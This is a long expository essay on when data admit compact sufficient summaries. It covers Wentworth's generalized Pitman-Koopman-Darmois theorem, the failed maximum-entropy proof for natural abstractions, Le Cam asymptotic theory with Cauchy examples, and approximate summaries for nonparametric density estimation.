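The gap between the theorem and its converse is wider in a network. A summary built from the stated form has to keep every reading that enters an exceptional term. In the river, the four terms in a cluster involve five neighbouring readings. With up to D clusters and D feature totals, the summary could take 6D numbers. If D is 2, that is 12 numbers, which is still tiny compared with 10,000.

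### Symmetry and slowly growing summaries

Symmetry can remove the exceptions. Suppose the same function φ describes how each sensor in the river depends on the one upstream. If a summary of 2,000 numbers exists, at most 8,000 of the 10,000 terms can be exceptions, and the rest have the exponential form. Since all the terms are the same function, they must all have that form. Cauchy noise does not produce it, so a uniform river with Cauchy noise has no smooth exact summary of 2,000 numbers or fewer.

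For independent draws from one distribution, any draw can swap places with any other. Wentworth swaps an exception with an ordinary variable, integrates out the rest, and finds that the exception must have the same exponential form, which recovers the original theorem. Wentworth suggests that models that apply the same rule repeatedly, as a recursive program does, might have enough symmetry for similar arguments.

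Many systems have much less symmetry than this, and their summaries can grow slowly with the number of variables n, which is impossible for independent draws from one smooth distribution. When a reader asked about summaries that grow like log n, Wentworth replied that the theorems apply to them directly. At any n where the summary is small enough compared with the data, most of the n variables must have the exponential form. In a network with k = 6 and a million variables, a summary of log₂ n numbers has about 20 entries, so at most about 720 variables can lack that form.

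Wentworth's example is a set of measurements of a car, such as the wheel sizes, the length of the axle, the number of gears and the volume of the cylinders. Now and then a measurement provides a new kind of information, and the summary needs another entry. Later measurements add to existing entries, and new kinds of information become rarer. Any growth slower than n, not just log n, gives a similar picture. A summary that grows this way seems a more realistic model of how people learn about an object than one whose size is fixed from the start.

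### Lang's formal version

Wentworth's posts leave some of the conditions implicit. Leon Lang wrote a formal proof for *Natural Abstractions*. It starts from any probability distribution that is a product of positive factors, each involving a few variables and θ. For a Bayes net, the factors are the conditional distributions of the variables given their parents.

Lang's version also covers *Markov random fields*, networks whose links have no direction. These often describe physical systems better than directed networks do. In a metal plate, for instance, heat flows both ways between neighbouring points, so neither point is naturally the parent of the other. By the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, the probability of such a system is a product with one factor for each maximal clique, a group of variables that are all directly linked to one another and to which no other variable can be added. Wentworth's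 post doesn't mention this case, but the same proof applies.

The statement in *Natural Abstractions* is still only "almost formal", because some regularity conditions need clarification. Wentworth's argument shows where such conditions matter:

- The summary has to be differentiable, or the chain rule doesn't apply. Wentworth expects that one could relax this a little, and Hipp's result for one-number summaries of independent draws shows that a weaker kind of smoothness is sometimes enough.
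- The factors have to be positive, or the log ratios can be infinite. This excludes exact constraints, such as two gears that always turn through precisely the same angle.
- The possible values can't depend on θ, a condition that Wentworth's post omits, as a reader pointed out.
- It must be possible to vary some of the variables continuously while the frozen ones stay put. This resembles the condition in the original theorem that the possible values form a region without gaps.

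### Why the theorem does not show that summaries are common

Generalized PKD derives the exponential form by assuming that a small summary exists, but it gives no reason to think that one does. If all we know about a system is that it is sparse, then either most of its variables have the exponential form or it has no small exact summary. We can't tell which from sparsity alone, because the river with Cauchy noise is just as sparse as the one with normal noise.

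Sparse interactions are common throughout physics, but this alone does not support the claim that most physical systems have small summaries. If anything, the theorem makes exact small summaries look rarer, because it rules them out for any sparse system in which too many variables depart from the exponential form.

Wentworth assumed that small summaries exist and drew a conclusion about their form. The post on generalized PKD predicts that "most abstractions" will mostly have the exponential form. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, he described the theorem as a hint that if natural abstractions work, exponential families are the right distributions to use for them. This form is useful because a program searching for abstractions could represent each one by a few features and their weights, instead of a whole probability distribution.

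Replying to a reader, Wentworth acknowledged that the theorem doesn't rule out high-dimensional correlations between distant parts of a system, and hoped that some other argument would. One candidate was the telephone theorem, Wentworth's result about which information survives as it passes through many layers of a system. Chan, Lang and Jenner reject this use of it in their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, because the telephone theorem doesn't limit how much information survives and holds even for a chain that preserves all information forever. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism, writing in response to their review that the step from conserved quantities to low dimension had come from intuitions about physics and was arguably not true in general.

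### The maximum-entropy conjecture

Wentworth also had a more ambitious conjecture. *Maxent and Abstractions*, a post from May 2022, proposes that in most real systems the detailed state x, given the high-level variables H that describe it, has the distribution

P(x | H) = (1/Z) · P(x) · exp( λ(H) · Σ f_i(x_i, parents of x_i) ).

This is the distribution that departs least from P(x) while giving certain sums of local features the right average values. The weights λ are the *Lagrange multipliers* of the optimization, one for each average. Under this conjecture, they carry the same information as the high-level variables. The idea is modeled on statistical mechanics, where the energy of a gas is a sum of local terms and its temperature sets the weight on that sum.

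If the conjecture were true, it would connect generalized PKD to natural abstractions. It would also help answer a question Wentworth raised on AXRP. One can maximize entropy under many kinds of constraints, so why do the distributions seen in practice so often come from constraints on average values? PKD shows that these are the distributions with compact summaries, but Wentworth conceded that this only draws attention to the question.

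*Maxent and Abstractions* offers two partial arguments for the conjecture. One starts from information about some variable X as it passes outward through successive layers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each of which separates X from everything beyond. The distribution of X given one layer is a weighted average of its distributions given the layer before:

P(X | M_{n+1}) = Σ P(X | M_n) · P(M_n | M_{n+1}).

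Averaging distributions tends to raise entropy and cannot lower it overall. Averaging is also linear, so Wentworth expects the quantities it preserves to be expected values. If everything else becomes as random as possible, the distribution should approach the one with the greatest entropy for those expected values. This would explain why the constraints are on expected values.

Wentworth called this argument "hand-wavy", though it had held up in computations on small systems. Because it treats information as moving along a single line of layers, it cannot show that the features are sums of local terms. It also does not limit the number of features. If no information is lost from one layer to the next, every function of X that the layers determine is conserved, and the list of features could be as long as the original description.

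The other argument does use generalized PKD. It starts with a system in state X⁰ and repeatedly redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others. Redrawing a variable erases information that only it contains, but information shared by many variables survives because the others restore it. After many redraws, the system reaches a state X^∞ that shares only this redundant information, F, with X⁰.

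Wentworth then puts X⁰ in the role of the unknown parameter and X^∞ in the role of the data. F is a sufficient summary, since it contains everything that the final state reveals about the initial one. Generalized PKD would give nearly the conjectured form, apart from some exceptions, if two further conditions held:

1. F is low-dimensional.
2. Given X⁰, the final state X^∞ still forms a sparse network.

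*Maxent and Abstractions* assumes that F is low-dimensional and asserts that the final state forms the same network as the original system. Even then, Wentworth saw a problem besides the exceptions, since in a finite system with some approximation, the information that survives redrawing might differ from the information that survives over long distances, and it isn't clear which should count as the natural abstractions.

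### The failed proof

Wentworth reported "a satisfying proof of the maxent form for natural abstractions on Bayes nets" in *The Plan* (late 2022), and planned to write it up as a paper and implement the algorithms it implied.

By March 2023, Wentworth had told Chan, Lang and Jenner of an error in the proof that the final state forms a sparse network. *Natural Abstractions* reports that Wentworth knew of no further evidence for the conjecture as stated and put the chance that it was false at 80 percent.

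A ring of coloured sites shows how this condition can fail. Each site is red, green or blue, and neighbours always have different colours. As we go around the ring, each step moves either forward or backward through the cycle red, green, blue. Redrawing one site can change its colour only if its two neighbours match. One of the steps on either side of it is then forward and the other backward, both before and after the change. The number of forward steps therefore never changes.

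Fixing that total makes distant parts of the ring dependent on each other. Suppose we know the colours of two sites that divide a long ring into two arcs. If the network had links only between neighbours, the arcs would be independent given those colours. But with a fixed total, more forward steps in one arc mean fewer in the other. The conserved quantity is a single whole number, yet the final state given X⁰ no longer fits the original network. The colours are discrete, so this example falls outside the exact setting of generalized PKD, but it shows that conserving a small amount of information can destroy the sparsity on which the argument depends.

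Lang proved generalized PKD separately, so the failure doesn't affect the theorem itself. But the failure removes the main argument for applying the theorem to natural abstractions, so *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* suggests that readers may want to give generalized PKD a lower priority.

In May 2023, Wentworth proposed another approach. If the redrawing process runs for only a limited number of steps, parts of the system that are far enough apart are exactly independent given the initial state, because no change can have reached both. One could then divide most of the system into large, well-separated regions and apply the version of generalized PKD for independent variables. But the gaps between the regions also contain variables, and Wentworth described the step that ignores them as "extremely sketchy". Even if the approach works, Wentworth expects a less tidy result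 than the 2022 conjecture. The approach would still require assuming that the surviving information is low-dimensional.

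## Large samples from a model outside the exponential family

Both versions of PKD are about exact summaries. When we reduce 10,000 readings to a few numbers, losing a hundredth of a bit rarely matters, and many models outside the exponential family have compact summaries if we allow that much loss. The Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre θ is a good test, because its smallest exact summary is the whole sorted sample.

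### Estimating the centre of a Cauchy distribution

The *score* of a reading x is the rate at which its log-likelihood changes with θ. For the Cauchy distribution it is

2(x−θ) / (1 + (x−θ)²).

The score is largest when x is one unit above θ and approaches zero as x moves far from θ, so distant draws hardly affect a good estimate. The Fisher information of one draw is the average squared score at the true θ, and Imperial College London's *Worked Example* on the Cauchy distribution calculates it as 1/2. The best possible estimate from a large sample of n draws therefore has a variance of about 1/(n/2) = 2/n.

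The sample median does a little worse. Its variance is about π²/4n, or 2.47/n, which is an efficiency of 0.81. It takes 1,234 readings to locate θ as precisely with the median as the best estimate does with 1,000. A single correction makes up the difference. Starting from the median M, we add up the scores at M and divide by the total information n/2, which gives

M + (4/n) · Σ (x_i − M) / (1 + (x_i − M)²).

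In large samples, this estimate has variance 2/n. The University of Toronto's *The Newton-Raphson algorithm* tests a close variant on 1,000 simulated samples of 100 readings and finds a variance of 0.0207, against a theoretical 0.02. Starting from the average of the middle 60 percent of the readings gives almost the same result, with a correlation of 0.9994 between the two corrected estimates. So two people who start with different rough estimates from the same data end up with practically the same summary. The ordinary mean is a bad starting point because it can be far from θ at any sample size. After one step from the mean, the variance was 3,707.

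A running total is enough to compute the rough estimate, without sorting the data. *Bahadur efficiency of the maximum likelihood estimator and one-step estimator…* (Akaoka, Okamura and Otobe, 2021) does this by averaging transformed readings and then undoing the transformation. One step from that estimate also reaches the best possible mean squared error.

Even the median is a good summary when the loss is measured in bits. By a rough calculation, keeping only the median loses about 0.15 bits of information about θ, however many readings there are. Keeping only the mean of 1,000 readings loses about 6 bits if the prior is broad. The loss from keeping only the corrected estimate shrinks towards zero as n grows.

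### Why one correction is enough

None of this is special to the Cauchy distribution. Take any smooth model with k parameters and true value θ₀. A sample of n draws locates θ to within roughly 1/√n, so only values of the form θ₀ + h/√n, with h of moderate size, remain plausible. Over that small range, we can expand the log-likelihood ratio to second order:

log [ P(x | θ₀ + h/√n) / P(x | θ₀) ] ≈ h·Δ − ½ h·I·h.

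Here Δ is the sum of the scores divided by √n, and I is the Fisher information, now a k-by-k matrix. The quadratic term involves an average over n draws, which converges to I. The cubic term is a sum of n contributions of size n^(−3/2), so it vanishes as n grows.

The right-hand side is exactly what a single draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean h and known covariance I⁻¹ would give. I is the only feature of the original model that remains. This property is *local asymptotic normality*, which Lucien Le Cam introduced in 1960. Yang (2002), in *Lucien Le Cam 1924–2000*, recounts that Le Cam's paper didn't require independent draws, and that the one-step estimate comes from the same expansion. To compute this estimate, one expands the log-likelihood around a rough estimate and moves to the peak of the resulting quadratic. The river sensors can therefore also have an approximate summary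 when, for example, the noise is logistic.

The *Bernstein-von Mises theorem* is the Bayesian counterpart. Le Cam (1986), in *On the Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, gives a version for independent draws. Its main conditions are:

- Different parameter values give different distributions, and enough data can tell the true value from distant ones.
- The model is smooth near the true value, with an invertible information matrix.
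- The prior has a density that is positive and well behaved near the true value.

One can then compute an estimate T and a k-by-k matrix Γ from the data such that the posterior approaches a normal distribution with mean T and covariance (nΓ)⁻¹. The *total variation* distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, tends to zero on average.

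The posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic, but for a Cauchy model no short list of numbers specifies it exactly. By this theorem, k estimates and a k-by-k matrix specify it almost exactly in large samples. The prior's effect also becomes negligible, so two Bayesians who start from different reasonable priors and see the same data need to keep the same numbers.

For the Cauchy centre, the summary is only T and Γ. In large samples Γ is unnecessary because it approaches the known value 1/2, but with 100 readings it still matters. In one sample that the University of Toronto published, the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak is 35.5, compared with a theoretical average of 50, so the 95 percent interval for θ is ±0.33 instead of ±0.28.

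### Approximate sufficiency

In the coin example, someone who had lost the record could use the head count to make up a fake one that was just as good. Le Cam's *deficiency* measures how nearly this is possible with an approximate summary. Let A_θ be the distribution of the summary and B_θ the distribution of the full data. As Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, defines it for experiments in general, the deficiency is

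δ(A, B) = inf over K of sup over θ of ‖K A_θ − B_θ‖,

where K is any random procedure that turns a summary into a fake data set without knowing θ, and the bars denote total variation. In words, we choose the best forger and then look at the θ for which the forgery is worst.

If a summary's deficiency is below ε, then for any decision procedure that uses the full data, and any loss between 0 and 1, some procedure that uses only the summary has an expected loss at most ε higher at every θ. An exactly sufficient statistic has zero deficiency. A statistic is *asymptotically sufficient* if its deficiency tends to zero as n grows.

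Near the true value, the corrected Cauchy estimate meets this standard but the median doesn't, because a procedure that doesn't depend on θ can't turn an estimate with variance 2.47/n into one with variance 2/n. By a rough calculation, its deficiency there levels off at no more than about 0.05 as n grows, so the median is still a usable summary.

*A note on insufficiency and the preservation of Fisher information* (Pollard, 2011) discusses a mixture model in which a statistic keeps all the Fisher information but isn't sufficient. By the expansion above, what the statistic discards should hardly matter in large samples.

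### The size in bits

*Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Hayashi and Tan, 2016) works out how much memory an approximate summary needs. For a variable with k+1 possible outcomes, storing the exact counts from n samples takes about k·log₂ n bits. Recovering the distribution of the data approximately requires only (k/2)·log₂ n bits plus a constant. Sampling noise makes each parameter estimate uncertain by about 1/√n, so recording it more finely is pointless. That leaves about √n distinguishable values per parameter, and storing one of them takes ½·log₂ n bits.

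The result also covers models outside the exponential family if the parameters lie in a bounded region and a good enough estimate exists. Hayashi and Tan prove that no code, even one allowed a large error, can have a smaller coefficient of log n. For the Cauchy centre, going from a thousand readings to a million adds only about 5 bits. The information matrix adds few bits, because an error of a few percent in it barely changes the posterior.

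### Learned summaries

Many scientists now use simulators that can generate data for any θ but whose likelihood is too hard to compute, such as simulations of how dark matter bends light. One method, approximate Bayesian computation, draws many values of θ from the prior, simulates a data set for each, and keeps the values whose simulated data resemble the real data. Large data sets almost never match closely, so researchers compare summaries instead, often produced by a neural network trained for the purpose.

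Hoffmann and Onnela (2022), in *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, recommend the summary that leaves the least uncertainty about θ on average over simulated data sets. This summary also has the most mutual information with θ. In large samples, methods that maximize Fisher information are equivalent to this approach.

The averaging is important because the posterior for a particular data set can be more uncertain than the prior. This happens for about 30 percent of data sets in one of Hoffmann and Onnela's examples, which uses four draws from a normal distribution of known mean. In those cases, a method that minimized uncertainty for the observed data alone would throw away a sufficient statistic. Hoffmann and Onnela also point out that with finite computing power, one can't generally verify that a learned summary has kept all the relevant information.

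### "KPD is a weak obstruction"

The post *KPD is a weak obstruction* considers an agent with limited memory that receives a lot of data. If the model is outside the exponential family, PKD seems to rule out a fixed-size summary for such an agent. The post asks whether brains, which compress their input heavily, must therefore either discard most of the relevant data or contain representations of exponential families.

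Its answer is that PKD assumes more than the agent needs. It calls a summary T of data D "Bayes sufficient" for a proposition A if

P(A | D) = P(A | T(D)).

A can be any proposition, such as "this picture contains a cat", not just one about a parameter. The agent also has to update its summary when new data E arrive, by computing T(D and E) from T(D) and E. Sufficiency alone doesn't guarantee that it can. The post solves this with running totals, for which T(D and E) = T(D) + T(E). For data whose order doesn't matter, the totals are the first few power sums.

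The second half of the post constructs models for which such totals are exactly sufficient. It extends the principle of maximum entropy, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far a distribution departs from a reference distribution q. The post allows a whole class of such measures, the *f-divergences*, and obtains

P(D | λ) = q(D) · F(λ·T(D)),

where the function F depends on the divergence. By the factorization criterion, T is sufficient for λ whatever F is. The Kullback-Leibler divergence makes F an exponential, and other choices can make it a power law. Except in the exponential case, the draws are not independent.

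A simple example shows that this way around PKD is real. Suppose an instrument has normal noise, but the size of the noise is itself random. If the instrument draws a new noise level for every reading, from a suitable distribution, the readings are independent Cauchy draws and have no compact exact summary. Now suppose it draws the level only once, when someone switches it on. Each reading taken by itself still has a Cauchy distribution, but the joint density is proportional to

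[ 1 + Σ (x_i − θ)² ]^(−(n+1)/2),

so Σx and Σx² are exactly sufficient for θ. This density has the post's power-law form. But the agent can't choose which kind of instrument it has. If the noise really does change from reading to reading, keeping those two totals is a disaster.

One reader made a similar objection in the comments. People can look at the world and guess where variables are independent or where a sufficient statistic exists, but the reader didn't see how to recognize a system that one of the new distributions would fit. The author replied that power laws are common in nature, that symmetries weaker than independence are common too, and that f-divergences are the broadest class with certain desirable properties, such as never increasing when one coarsens the data. These are good reasons to want models outside the exponential family, but we can't tell from them which divergence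 suits a given system.

The post's thought experiment shows that the choice of divergence matters. A machine makes sheets of graphene from two carbon isotopes, and the weight of a sheet reveals the overall proportion of each. Every divergence yields a model that matches this proportion, but the models differ in how they distribute the isotopes among groups of six atoms.

Another comment points out that a picture of a cat no longer shows a cat if we shuffle its pixels. The agent would need to find other symmetries, perhaps approximate ones such as reflection or rescaling, to compress images this way.

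Approximation offers an easier way out, and it works for independent draws. An agent that has reduced two large batches of Cauchy readings to estimates T₁ and T₂, with total information J₁ and J₂, can combine them as

J = J₁ + J₂ and T = (J₁T₁ + J₂T₂) / J.

J and J·T are running totals, which meets the post's requirement, but the batches must be large. If each batch is a single reading, every T is that reading and every J is 2, so the formula gives the ordinary mean. Brains could therefore compress data from many models outside the exponential family without losing much, provided they kept a reasonable number of raw observations before summarizing them.

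### Does an approximate summary imply an approximately exponential model?

Wentworth expects an approximate version of generalized PKD to hold. The steps of the proof are smooth, so a distribution with an approximate low-dimensional summary should have approximately the exponential form.

Near the true value, the Cauchy model bears this out. If θ is close to 0, the evidence that a reading x gives for θ over 0 is approximately

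θ · 2x/(1+x²) − θ² · (1−x²)/(1+x²)².

This is an exponential form with two features. But if θ could be anywhere between 0 and 1,000, these features would be almost useless for distinguishing 500 from 501, because both are nearly flat there. An exponential model that was accurate over the whole range would need separate features for each stretch, probably hundreds in total. Yet an estimate and its precision would contain almost all the information about θ in a large sample. So a model can have an approximate two-number summary without being close to an exponential model with two features.

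The proof of PKD compares the likelihoods of all parameter values on all possible samples. An approximate summary has to be accurate only for typical samples and for parameter values near the one that produced them. The agent can also find the rough centre of the data before deciding which features to add up.

A weaker version of Wentworth's claim holds for this model. Suppose we already know θ to within one unit either way. By a rough calculation, a dozen fixed features are enough to reproduce the log-likelihood of 1,000 Cauchy readings to within 0.01 over that range, and about 20 are enough for a million. The model is then approximately an exponential family, with a number of features that grows like log n. An agent could keep a running total of each feature, updating it with each reading.

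### Where the approximation fails

A normal curve can fit the likelihood poorly when the sample is small. With two Cauchy readings, the likelihood has two equal peaks whenever the readings are more than 2 units apart, which happens half the time, and a normal curve has only one peak. The theorems above are about the limit of large n and don't specify how large n must be for a normal curve to fit well in a particular model.

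Large samples can still produce extra peaks, but the likelihood there is too small to affect the posterior. According to a 1985 result by J. Reeds, cited by the University of Toronto, the chance of more than one peak approaches about 27 percent as the sample grows. Roughly, this chance doesn't fall to zero because a stray reading can produce its own peak only if it is more than about 2n from the centre, and the expected number of such readings is 1/π at any large n. Extra peaks can still mislead an algorithm that starts in a bad place. When it started from the mean of 100 readings and took as many steps as it needed, it found the right peak in only 524 of 1,000 samples.

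*Singular models.* Suppose each draw comes from a standard normal distribution with probability 1−w, and from a normal distribution centred on μ with probability w, where w and μ are unknown. If all the data in fact come from the standard normal, the true distribution is given by w = 0 with any μ, or μ = 0 with any w. Two of Le Cam's conditions then fail, because different parameter values give the same distribution and the information matrix isn't invertible. The posterior spreads out along the two crossing lines w = 0 and μ = 0, so no single estimate and matrix can describe it.

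There may still be a compact summary of another kind. If we know that μ is between −1 and 1, a rough calculation suggests that the first half-dozen power sums contain nearly everything the data reveal about w and μ. Dropping the higher power sums, as *KPD is a weak obstruction* proposes, therefore works approximately here for independent draws. The uniform distribution with an unknown upper limit isn't locally asymptotically normal either, yet the largest reading is an exact summary. *Remembering Lucien Le Cam* (Institute of Mathematical Statistics, 2021) notes that Le Cam extended the theory to cover such models.

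*Many parameters.* The matrix for k parameters has k(k+1)/2 separate entries. With a million draws of a single quantity, the estimates and the matrix together outnumber the data once k exceeds about 1,400. Computing the matrix from the estimates sometimes saves space, but the normal approximation may also get worse as k grows. Mariucci gives a bound due to Carter for n draws that fall into m categories of similar probability. It limits the Le Cam distance between the counts and their normal approximation to at most a constant times m·ln m/√n. The Le Cam distance is the larger of the deficiencies in the two directions. For a million draws, m·ln m/√n is about 0.02 with 10 categories and more than 1 with 200, where the bound guarantees very little.

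Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, bounded the information lost by having only the first m of n draws. By one measure, the loss is at most √(2D(n−m)/n), where D reflects the dimension of the parameter space. If D is 5, leaving out the last of a million draws loses at most about 0.003. If D grows in proportion to n, the bound for leaving out one draw doesn't shrink as n grows. Le Cam also gave examples with infinitely many parameters in which one more draw can add substantial information, however many came before it.

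## Learning an unknown curve

Even an ordinary model can have infinitely many parameters. Suppose an emergency line logs the time of every call, and we want to know how call volume varies over the day. Let x be the time of a call as a fraction of the day, and f(x) the probability density of calls at that time. We treat the calls as independent and assume only that f is a smooth curve that joins up with itself at midnight. Statisticians call this a *nonparametric* problem, because no fixed list of numbers specifies the curve.

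### The exact summary is the whole sample

The order of the calls doesn't matter, so the sorted list of times is sufficient. To see that nothing smaller is, consider only the gentle curves

f(x) = 1 + a·cos(2πx) + b·sin(2πx),

with a and b small. A summary that is sufficient for all smooth curves is also sufficient for these, so it must determine the likelihood of each of them relative to a flat curve. For n calls, this is the product of the n factors 1 + a·cos(2πx_i) + b·sin(2πx_i). The product is a polynomial in a and b, and a polynomial splits into irreducible factors in only one way. Each factor contains the cosine and sine for one call, which together give its time. Anyone with a sufficient summary can therefore recover the whole sorted list.

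Mattner's *Minimal sufficiency of order statistics in convex models* (2001) proves this for a much larger class of models. A model is *convex* if every mixture of two of its distributions also belongs to it. The set of all smooth densities is one example. If the distributions in a convex model all have densities, and the only sufficient summary of a single draw is the draw itself, then the sorted sample is minimal sufficient at every sample size.

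Knowing a few facts about the curve in advance doesn't help. Suppose we know the exact mean and variance of some quantity but nothing else about its density. By another of Mattner's theorems, the model that contains every density with that mean and variance still needs the whole sorted sample, even though the principle of maximum entropy would select a normal distribution.

The sorted sample is not always minimal outside the exponential family. Mattner describes an example due to Torgersen, in which a normal density is multiplied by a periodic function and the result is shifted by an unknown amount. The sum of the readings, together with each reading's remainder after division by the period, is sufficient. This summary discards a little information, namely how the whole periods are divided among the readings, but the n remainders alone are as many numbers as the data.

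Even a model with only one parameter can lack an exact compact summary. *Complete order statistics in parametric models* (Mattner, 1996) shows that for most smooth perturbations of any smooth one-parameter model, including arbitrarily small ones, the sorted sample is minimal sufficient. "Most" is meant here in a topological sense, not a probabilistic one. In that sense, exact compact summaries are exceptions among smooth models, and a tiny change to the model can destroy them.

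The same paper shows that a small change in the model can abruptly change which unbiased estimate is best. The mean and variance of a Poisson distribution are equal, so if counts follow it exactly, the sample mean is the best unbiased estimate of their variance. Under most models close to the Poisson, the best unbiased estimate is the sample variance. For Poisson data with mean λ, the variance of the sample variance is more than 1+2λ times that of the sample mean. Mattner does not recommend switching to the sample variance, since the sample mean can still have the smaller average squared error when the model is nearly Poisson.

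### An approximate summary that grows with the data

Diaconis suggested letting a summary grow or letting it be approximate. For an unknown curve we need to do both. We can write f as a sum of waves,

f(x) = 1 + c₁·φ₁(x) + c₂·φ₂(x) + …,

where the φ_j are sines and cosines of increasing frequency, scaled so that each has a mean square of 1. The coefficient c_j is the expected value of φ_j(x), so the average of φ_j over the calls is an estimate of it. Our summary consists of the first m of these averages.

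Such a summary has two sources of error. If f has s well-behaved derivatives, its coefficients shrink quickly, and leaving out all those beyond the m-th contributes a squared bias that falls like m^(−2s). Each average we keep has a variance of about 1/n, so together they contribute about m/n. Increasing m reduces the bias but adds noise. The total error is close to its minimum when the two are equal:

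m^(−2s) = m/n, which gives m = n^(1/(2s+1)).

For s = 2, this gives about 10 coefficients for 100,000 calls and 100 for 10 billion. The typical error in the curve is about 1 percent of the average call rate in the smaller sample and 0.01 percent in the larger one. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the calculation ignores constants that depend on how sharply the curve bends.

The m averages are also the exact sufficient statistics of an exponential family with φ₁, …, φ_m as its features. Adding features as the data accumulate therefore gives a sequence of exponential families. Andrew Barron and Chyong-Hwa Sheu studied approximations of this kind in 1991.

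A summary can be good enough for drawing the curve without being nearly sufficient, because the coefficients just beyond the cutoff are about as large as the noise in their estimates, and there may be many of them. For the deficiency to be small, the sum of the discarded squared coefficients must be small compared with 1/n. By a rough calculation, this requires m to be well above n^(1/(2s)). For s = 2, that threshold is 18 for 100,000 calls and 316 for 10 billion, so the summary can still be very compact. When s is 1/2 or less, this way of summarizing saves nothing.

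Two observers with separate logs of 100,000 calls would agree closely about the coarse shape of the curve and less well about its details. Near the cutoff, where signal and noise are about equal, their estimates would have a correlation of about one half. They might also choose different cutoffs. An observer who assumes s = 1 keeps about 46 coefficients, and one who assumes s = 2 keeps 10 of those 46.

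The outlook is worse when each draw consists of d measurements. Reaching a given frequency in every direction now takes many more waves, so the squared bias falls only like m^(−2s/d), and

m = n^(d/(2s+d)).

With s = 2 and d = 20, the exponent is 5/6, so 100,000 draws give about 15,000 coefficients, or one for every seven draws. The typical error is still around 40 percent of the average density. The list of coefficients is shorter than the data, since each draw contains 20 numbers, but the number of coefficients grows almost as fast as the number of draws. Near-sufficiency is even harder to achieve because it requires s to be greater than d/2.

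High-dimensional data can have compact summaries if the unknown curve is simple enough. If s is also 20, the exponent falls to 1/3 and 46 coefficients are enough. With s = 2, 46 are also enough if only two of the 20 measurements have an unknown distribution and the rest are irrelevant to it, like most variables that could affect the sled.

### What replaces a finite statistic

For a smooth model with k parameters, a large sample is nearly equivalent to one draw from a k-dimensional normal distribution. For an unknown curve, the counterpart of that draw is a noisy recording of the whole curve. In 1996, Lawrence Brown and Mark Low proved such a result for regression, and Michael Nussbaum proved one for densities. Nussbaum showed that n draws from a density f are nearly equivalent to observing √f(x) in *white noise*, which is static of equal strength at every frequency. The strength of the noise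 is proportional to 1/√n.

Mariucci explains Carter's constructive proof. We divide the range into narrow bins and count the draws in each. Because f is smooth, the exact positions within a bin add almost no information about it, and someone who had only the counts could generate fake draws nearly as useful as the real ones. We then replace the counts with normal variables. Taking square roots makes the noise uniform, because the square root of a large count has a standard deviation of about 1/2 whatever its expected value. Finally, we join these variables into a continuous signal.

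This is useful because the white noise model is much easier to analyse. It gives one independent, normally distributed reading of each coefficient of √f, so we can see directly which coefficients stand out from the noise. Mariucci (2015) explains in *Asymptotic equivalence for density estimation and gaussian white noise* that any large-sample bound on expected loss carries over from one model to the other, as long as the loss is bounded.

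Nussbaum's result requires the density f to have smoothness greater than 1/2 and to stay above some fixed positive level. *Equivalence theory for density estimation, Poisson processes and Gaussian white noise* cites a 1998 example by Brown and Cun-Hui Zhang in which equivalence fails at smoothness exactly 1/2. *Asymptotic nonequivalence of density estimation and Gaussian white noise for small densities* (2018) proves that without a minimum density, equivalence fails however smooth the curve is. Roughly, this is because the count in a bin isn't approximately normal when we expect only one or two draws there.

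A Bayesian can instead build an infinite-dimensional model out of exponential families. For any division of the day into bins, the counts are sufficient for the bin probabilities. Different divisions are consistent with one another, because merging two bins just adds their counts and probabilities. Orbanz (2010), in *Conjugate Projective Limits*, proves that a consistent collection of such models defines a single infinite-dimensional model, and that the limit of their sufficient statistics is sufficient for it. If the pieces are exponential families with the standard priors, the posterior still depends on the data only through running totals:

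(λ, γ) becomes (λ + n, γ + Σ S(x_i)).

Here λ measures how much evidence the prior and data provide, and γ accumulates the features S. γ is now infinite-dimensional and need not be any smaller than the data. In the limit of ever finer bins, we get the *Dirichlet process*, a widely used prior over distributions, in which γ gains a spike at every observed value. For our call times, these spikes amount to the sorted list. By contrast, in a Gaussian model of n complete noisy recordings of the same curve, the average recording is sufficient, so n curves reduce to one.

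The Dirichlet process can still give a compact summary if the data follow it. Distributions drawn from this prior put all their probability on separate points, so values repeat. With a prior weight of 10, a million draws contain only about 115 distinct values, and these values and their counts are a sufficient statistic.

In an earlier paper, *Construction of Nonparametric Bayesian Models from Parametric Bayes Equations*, Orbanz finds that building a model with such simple updates essentially requires exponential families as the pieces. The form in PKD therefore carries over to infinite dimensions, but compactness does not. Orbanz and Teh (2010) point out in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models* that such a model uses only finitely many of its dimensions to explain a finite sample. The growing list of wave coefficients follows the same pattern.

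Kernel exponential families reach infinite dimensions more directly. In *Density Estimation in Infinite Dimensional Exponential Families* (2013), the parameter is a function f, and the density is proportional to q(x)·exp(f(x)) for a fixed q. The function f belongs to a space where f(x) is the inner product of f with another function, k(x, ·), which is often a bump centred on x. Each draw's feature is then its bump, and the sum of the bumps is a sufficient statistic. For bell-shaped bumps, this sum determines the position of every draw, so the exact summary is again the whole sample. But the sum is very smooth, so a short list of coefficients can approximate it well.

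### Predictive information

So far we have counted coefficients. To compare an unknown curve with a coin or a time series, it is better to count bits. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define *predictive information* as the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of data. If S(N) is the entropy of N observations, the information they provide about the next N′ is

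S(N) + S(N′) − S(N + N′).

Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to the number of observations, N, cancels out of the predictive information. The rest grows more slowly than N, so as the record gets longer, the fraction of its information that is predictive shrinks toward zero.

When the draws are independent given some unknown parameters, past draws help predict future ones only by giving information about those parameters. Over an unlimited future, the predictive information therefore equals the mutual information between the past draws and the parameters. This was about 4.4 bits for 1,000 flips of the coin. A summary that keeps everything useful for prediction needs at least this many bits, and often more.

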